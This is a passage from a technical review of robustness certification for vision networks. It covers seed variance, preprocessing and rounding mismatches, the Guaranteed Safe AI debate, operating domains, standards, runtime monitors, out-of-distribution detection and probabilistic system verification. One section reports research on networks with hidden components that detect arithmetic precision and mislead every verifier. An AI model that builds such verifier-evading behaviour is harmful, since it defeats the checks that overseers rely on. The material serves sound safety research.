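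The proposed remedy, FourierMix, randomly changes the strength and position of an image's patterns at every frequency during training and penalises inconsistent predictions. On CIFAR-10, it raised the radius for low-frequency corruptions from 0.301 to 0.384. A simpler consistency penalty with ordinary noise achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 0.346. FourierMix hardly closed the gap on ImageNet, where low-frequency corruptions still reduced the radius by about two thirds, from 0.750 to 0.239.

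### The same design, trained again

A certificate applies to one set of weights. Retraining the network, even on the same data, changes the weights because training depends on random choices, such as the starting weights. A number called the *seed* determines these choices.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. The networks had almost identical accuracy, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each network, with up to five minutes per image. At an L∞ radius of 0.007, the share of images certified averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For networks that classified images of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost, the standard deviation reached 11.8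 points.

The MNIST figure partly reflects the choice of radius. The mean certified share fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so two networks can have very different scores at 0.007 even when the changes they tolerate differ by only about 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level. Timeouts may also account for some of the spread. These networks had ordinary training, so networks trained for certification at larger radii may vary less.

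Even so, the result casts doubt on small improvements in the literature. Le and Cao list 11 papers that reported gains of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness without confidence intervals. One lucky seed might produce a gain of that size.

Another test split the 100 images into halves to check whether the networks that scored well on one half also scored well on the other. On MNIST they did, with a correlation of at least 96.6% between the halves. On the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. The small number of images could explain much of this. At the radius where the correlation was lowest, the networks' scores had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 4.9 points in a test of 100 images.

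Le and Cao advise against verifying several networks and keeping the best, because that treats the random seed as a setting to tune. This advice seems too strict if the developer then verifies the chosen network on fresh images. However, the developer can't verify one network and deploy another from a later training run, so each monthly update with new driving data needs new proofs.

### The same weights, a different program

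Even with identical weights, the program in the vehicle can differ from the function in the proof. *The CAISAR Platform* describes one common cause. Most systems rescale each picture before the network receives it, usually in surrounding software that is not part of the network file the verifier reads. Suppose the software subtracts an average from each pixel value and divides by 0.25. A change of 0.03 in the rescaled values is then a change of 0.0075 in the picture. If an engineer intends a limit of 0.03 for the picture and the verifier applies it to the rescaled values, the proof covers only a quarter of the intended range, and the result doesn't show the mistake.

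CAISAR lets the user write such steps into the specification. It then adds them to the network's graph as operations and passes the combined network to existing verifiers. This helps only with steps the user has included, and a camera system may also crop, resize and compress its pictures.

Rounding, which most verifiers ignore, is another cause. It makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Adding a small number to a huge one and then subtracting the huge one can give zero, while subtracting the huge number from itself first and then adding the small one gives the small number. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next, so the same picture can produce slightly different scores.

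Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still be wrong about the deployed network. Verifying with greater precision does not help, because the deployed network still rounds. They also built networks with hidden components that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change the network's behaviour accordingly. In their tests, these networks misled every verifier.

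How much rounding matters depends on who supplied the network. If nobody has tampered with the network, rounding usually shifts the scores only slightly, so an engineer can allow for it by requiring a proof that the correct class leads by at least a small margin. That margin doesn't protect against a supplier who designed the network to exploit rounding. Szász and colleagues mention that fixed-point arithmetic might make it possible to prove properties of the deployed program, because its rounding errors can be firmly bounded.

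### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

There is also a wider dispute about how much a proof can guarantee about the real world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee would need a *world model* that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

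Robustness specifications relate a network's inputs to its outputs, such as a foggy picture to the label the network gives it. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that relate inputs to outcomes, such as whether a car collides with something after its camera takes a foggy picture. That would require a model of brakes, tyres and pedestrians as well as of fog.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objected to this in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used a formal tool to rule out failures from bugs in the onboard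 software. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave 80% of the risk. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof.

These objections apply to corruption specifications. A perturbation set is a small world model, since it describes what weather and optics can do to a picture. When a network is proved robust to fog generated by a formula, the remaining doubt is whether the formula matches real fog. This can be an improvement, because comparing a formula that has two settings with photographs of real fog is much easier than inspecting millions of weights.

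Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection. They answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proved specification holds for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

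A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the specification holds for the whole hour with a probability of at least 96.5%. But establishing that value of $\varepsilon$ by counting would take about 3 million independent observations without an error, so the guarantee again depends on testing.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann mainly argues that a world model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees supports a valid proof as long as the temperature stays below 50. Monitors could detect when conditions depart from the model during use, and cryptographic checks on trusted hardware could tie a proof to a particular machine. Ammann limits the proposal to areas with well-understood science,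 such as power grids, and does not recommend it for chatbots.

In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the claim that such cautious models could be both correct and useful, and asked for a demonstration. Whether a cautious model of a corruption can be both depends on the corruption. If the distance to each object is uncertain by 10%, an engineer can widen the fog formula to allow for it and still have a fairly small set of images. But a set guaranteed to contain every effect of a moving camera or a dirty lens can be so large that, like a large norm ball, it includes images with different correct answers.

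Steve Omohundro argued in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. A commenter replied that proving a program does what its designer wants is feasible, but proving that it harms nothing else requires a description of everything it could harm. Robustness proofs have the same limitation, since they can cover the corruptions listed in a specification but would need a description of unforeseen ones to cover those too.

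Omohundro's example of machines that synthesise DNA avoids the need for such a description. The machine would make only sequences on an approved list, so it would refuse even dangerous ones that nobody has thought of, without having to prove that any sequence is harmless. A camera system can use the same idea if its designers control the conditions. In a factory, an enclosed inspection camera with a fixed lamp and a clean window encounters few corruptions outside a short specification. A car's designers cannot control the weather, so the car would need some way to recognise conditions that its specification does not cover.

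## Dealing with corruptions outside the specification

Designers cannot control corruptions such as bad weather, but they can limit the harm by restricting the conditions in which a system runs, detecting unfamiliar inputs during use, or checking whether an existing proof still applies in a new environment. Each measure keeps part of the original guarantee but depends on a new assumption.

### Restricting the conditions of use

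An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which an automated system may run, such as motorways in daylight at speeds up to 90 km/h. A robustness proof covers the settings of a corruption, so engineers have to translate these conditions into ranges of those settings.

For fog, they can use the formula that includes distance, in which an object at distance $d$ keeps a share $e^{-\beta d}$ of its original signal. One common definition of visibility $V$ is the distance at which this share falls to 5%, which gives

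$$V = \frac{\ln 20}{\beta} \approx \frac{3}{\beta}$$

Suppose a manufacturer wants to approve a camera for use in fog with visibility down to 200 metres. The corresponding fog densities run from 0 to 0.015 per metre. At the highest density, 41% of the original signal from a pedestrian 60 metres away reaches the camera. A certificate that holds for every density in this range covers all the permitted fog.

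The car also needs a visibility sensor so that it can stop relying on the camera when the fog gets too thick. If the sensor can read up to 20% too high, the car has to start handing over control to the driver at a reading of 240 metres, because the true visibility may then be only 200. The driver may need ten seconds to take over, and a car at 90 km/h travels 250 metres in that time. If visibility can drop to 150 metres over that distance, the specification and its proof have to extend to a density of 0.02, which is beyond the permitted range.

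Within the domain, the original certificates still hold if the sensor and the fog formula are accurate and the list of conditions is complete. A visibility condition alone does not exclude a muddy lens or a low sun on a clear day. At night, fog scatters light from the car's headlights back into the camera. The formula leaves this out, so the engineers must either exclude darkness from the domain or use another formula.

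### Unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a working camera missing a pedestrian in fog. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can redesign the system to handle a known hazardous scenario or exclude that scenario from the operational design domain.

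Vehicle developers have to search for unknown hazards, for example with long road tests, randomised simulations and unusual combinations of conditions. Since they can never show that no unknown hazards remain, they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and they keep looking for new hazards after the vehicle goes on sale.

Engineers can estimate how often incidents will have unforeseen causes without describing those causes. Suppose they sort 2,000 hazardous incidents by cause and find that 30 causes occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident has a new cause is then 30/2,000, or 1.5%. This estimate assumes that future driving resembles the driving that produced the incidents, so it could be far too low for a car that moves from a dry country to a snowy one.

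### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks of a proof

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) gives a method for proving robustness properties of neural networks. It defines a network's *domain* as the set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment. In one example, a face-recognition system needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically requires more than 70% of the face to be visible.

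ISO requires the attributes of the domain to be clearly defined. It also requires anyone who wants to prove that a network copes with noisy inputs to state a stability property, which describes how far the output stays the same over a given domain. ISO recommends that the robustness specification set bounds on the attributes and that the training data represent the data expected in use.

The standard describes specifications as proxies for environmental conditions and warns that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples in the data set. A developer who follows the standard will have a claim with clear limits, but it will still cover only the attributes listed in the specification.

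### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

EU law sets a broader and vaguer duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their operating environment. High-risk uses include safety components in transport infrastructure and in products such as surgical robots, according to the Commission's *AI Act* page.

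These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed both dates partly because the technical standards were late. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, but by October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

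In the version of the Act published in 2024, Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, such as ordinary cars, although the EU has to take it into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

Article 15 gives no perturbation set, radius or failure rate, and its wording isn't limited to faults the developer foresaw. A certificate for a list of corruptions would therefore be useful evidence of robustness, but it would not be enough on its own to determine whether a system complies.

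### Runtime monitors

A *runtime monitor* checks the inputs while a system runs and triggers a fallback when a check fails. A self-driving car, for example, might slow down, switch to radar or hand over to the driver. The fallback must not depend on the faulty part. If mud on the camera triggered the fallback, a car that uses the same camera to steer to the hard shoulder may fail for the same reason.

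The visibility sensor monitors physical conditions. Other monitors examine the picture or the network's internal features, and what a monitor can miss depends on what it examines. The two-pixel network used earlier tolerates brightness shifts of up to 0.1, so a monitor could accept any picture whose average brightness is within 0.1 of the original's 0.4. But halving the contrast leaves the average at 0.4, so this monitor would accept the altered picture even though the network gets it wrong.

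A monitor of the first hidden unit would do better, because halving the contrast lowers that unit's value from 0.4 to 0.2. The engineer still has to choose a threshold, and the right one for contrast changes to the original picture is 0.25. A threshold of 0.3 would reject a milder change that the network handles correctly, and one of 0.15 would let the failure through. An engineer who had never thought of contrast would have no examples to use in finding the right threshold.

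*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses the features of a large pretrained vision network. The monitor measures the distance between the current picture's features and those of reference pictures, then compares it with a threshold. In one example, the reference pictures show a robot gripper that is not holding an object, and the threshold is 0.409. Four successive frames have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth, where the gripper has grasped the object. A similar monitor for corruptions could use reference pictures from inside the operational design domain.

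Kapoor and colleagues calibrate thresholds with *conformal prediction*. In its basic form, an engineer measures the distances for 99 normal pictures and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest. The distance for a new normal picture then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The guarantee requires the new picture to be *exchangeable* with the 99, meaning that it comes from the same source and that the order of the pictures carries no information.

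This calculation limits false alarms but doesn't show how many pictures with an unforeseen corruption the monitor will catch, because those pictures are not exchangeable with the normal ones. A 5% false alarm rate is also high for a camera that takes ten pictures a second, since it allows 1,800 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce that number but delay the response to a real problem.

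### Which inputs should trigger an alarm

A monitor needs its own specification of which inputs it must accept and which it must reject. Researchers in *out-of-distribution detection*, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, disagree about what that specification should be. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) notes that some want detectors to reject only new kinds of object and expect the classifier to cope with every change in appearance. The paper argues that a change in appearance can also make the task impossible, and that the detector should then reject the picture. It acknowledges that there is no universal definition of the boundary between changes the classifier should cope with and changes that make the task impossible.

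A reasonable rule for a system with a robustness specification is to accept every input in the specified range and reject any input outside it that the network may get wrong. A detector can't apply this rule directly because it has no correct answer to compare with the network's output.

Detecting corruptions from a network's features is also difficult. Developers train networks to produce the same output for clean and noisy versions of a picture, so a successful network discards much of the evidence of the noise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this aim conflicts with using the network's predictions to detect changes in appearance. Failing to detect the noise does no harm if the network handles it correctly, but it is dangerous if the corruption changes the features so that the network makes a wrong prediction with high confidence.

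Detectors have done poorly in recent tests. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) required detectors to accept sketches, paintings and other altered pictures of known objects while rejecting unaltered pictures of unknown ones. Existing detectors had false positive rates between 78.9% and 97.9%. In this field, the false positive rate is usually the share of unknown objects a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known ones. The paper's own method reached 55.8%, but the full version processes only about one picture per second. A faster variant processes 85 per second and had a false positive rate of 80.2%.

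These figures concern unknown objects, but they illustrate what such error rates would mean in use. Suppose 1% of a camera's pictures fall outside the specification, and a detector lets 55.8% of those through to the network while rejecting 5% of normal pictures. It would correctly reject 0.44% of all pictures and wrongly reject 4.95%, so more than nine in ten rejections would be mistaken.

A detector's performance on one kind of change is also a poor guide to its performance on another. *TASTE* (2026) tested detectors on new data sets, common corruptions, geometric changes and adversarial examples, and found that the performance of existing methods depends on the kind of change. A detector tuned on fog and blur may therefore miss a corruption that its designers did not foresee, and the classifier may fail on the same corruption.

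### Certified detection

In 2020 and 2021, researchers produced certificates for outlier detectors. These results use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen normal picture gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen outlier. Random guessing gives 50%. The *guaranteed AUC* is calculated using a proven upper limit on the confidence each outlier can reach when it is changed in the most damaging way within a norm ball.

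Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, combined a classifier with a small second network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that a picture is normal. The final probability of class $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\,p_{\text{class}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. When $q$ is low, all classes get nearly equal probabilities, however sure the classifier is. With ten classes, a proof that $q$ stays below 0.2 throughout a ball also proves that confidence stays below $0.2 + 0.8/10$, or 28%. Only the small network needs a verifier, so the classifier can be of any size.

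The table gives results for an L∞ radius of 0.01.

| Normal pictures | Outliers | AUC, outliers unchanged | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 91.5% | 19.7% |
| ImageNet animals | Flowers | 96.9% | 57.5% |
| ImageNet animals | Cars | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet animals | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.4% |

Meinke and colleagues' method reached 94.99% classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.01% for ordinary training. An earlier method, from *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), built the guarantee into the classifier itself and reached only about 87% when they retrained it.

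However, a monitor needs a threshold, and AUC averages over all thresholds. Meinke and colleagues report that no method at the time could give a useful bound on the false positive rate when an attacker may alter the outliers. The certificates also apply only to balls around sampled outliers, such as flowers and cars. They do not cover corrupted versions of normal pictures, such as a foggy road. Meinke and colleagues left these out because a detector should accept some of them, such as those with ordinary camera noise.

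Also in 2021, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, certified networks that had not been trained to be verifiable. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 pictures as outliers and a radius of 0.001, they raised the guaranteed AUC from 0% to 29%. They also replaced worst-case changes with random noise from a family of distributions. On handwritten digits, with letters as outliers, this raised the guaranteed AUC from 5% to 23%. The proof assumes that the noise is independent across pixels and averages zero. This is plausible for sensor noise but excludes fog, which changes all the pixels together. They warn that an inaccurate model of the uncertainty can make a system look more reliable than it is.

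### Proofs about a whole system

A car that misses a pedestrian in one image may still avoid a collision if it detects the pedestrian in the next. A *conservative perception model* describes how often perception fails in each situation, with enough allowance for error that it never makes the system look safer than it is. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, built such models for automatic emergency braking in a driving simulator.

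Suppose a detector finds an obstacle in 80 of 100 test pictures at a certain distance. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 71% to 87%. If the car fails to brake only when the detector misses three times in a row, the estimated risk is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. A verifier uses the lowest success rate in the interval, which raises the estimate to $0.29^3$, or 2.4%. Cleaveland and colleagues also allow for changes in the success rate within each range of distances, since a detector that works at 20 metres may do worse at 30.

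Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that the misses are independent once the distance is known. Mud on the lens breaks this assumption because it stays there from one picture to the next. If it caused all the misses in the example, the risk would be 20%.

### Testing whether the model still fits

Even a conservative model describes only the environment that supplied its data. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, therefore joined the proof to a test of the model in a new environment. Their method has three steps:

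1. Divide the system's possible states into tiles. For each tile, use test data to compute an interval for how often each size of perception error occurs.
2. Use a model checker, a program that examines every behaviour the intervals allow, to find the lowest possible probability of success, $1-\beta$.
3. Collect data in the new environment and compute the probability, $1-\gamma$, that its error rates lie within the old intervals.

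The intended guarantee is nested: with confidence $1-\gamma$, the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least $1-\beta$.

In the main experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target without hitting a wall, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The proved probability of success from the starting corner was 69%. Peper and colleagues then collected 1,000 runs in each of 14 environments, ten of which had a constant bias in the position estimates.

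| Environment | Bias | Measured success | Confidence that the model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (four data sets) | 0 | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Shifted (ten data sets) | 2.45 to 3.00 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0% |

The test separated the two groups perfectly, but they were easy to separate because Peper and colleagues left out environments with biases between 0 and 2.45, which they could not classify conclusively. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the test would detect a shift that lowers success from 100% to 90%.

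The reported confidence is also too weak for the nested guarantee. It is the median over the tiles, so almost half of them could fit badly without affecting it. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate, but they state their theorem for a more conservative version. A joint guarantee is hard to get with 576 tiles, because even if each fitted with an independent probability of 99%, there would be only a 0.3% chance that all of them did.

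Counting successful runs gave a much better bound in this case. In the unchanged environments, 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs put the success rate above 99.4% with 99% confidence. The model is more useful where failed runs would be dangerous, because engineers can collect perception errors without letting the system drive itself.

In a second experiment, a simulated car had to climb a hill while a vision network estimated its position from noisy images. The proved success rate was 99.91%, but only from starting points a few steps from the goal and at or near top speed. Peper and colleagues checked the model's fit only on new data with the same level of noise, so they did not test this system on an unforeseen corruption.

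A successful check establishes only a probability of success in the new environment, and this depends on the new data being representative. The data must also include the system's true position, so engineers would normally run the check before deployment and repeat it when conditions change. A check in October with a clean lens would not cover the first snowfall or road salt on the lens in January.
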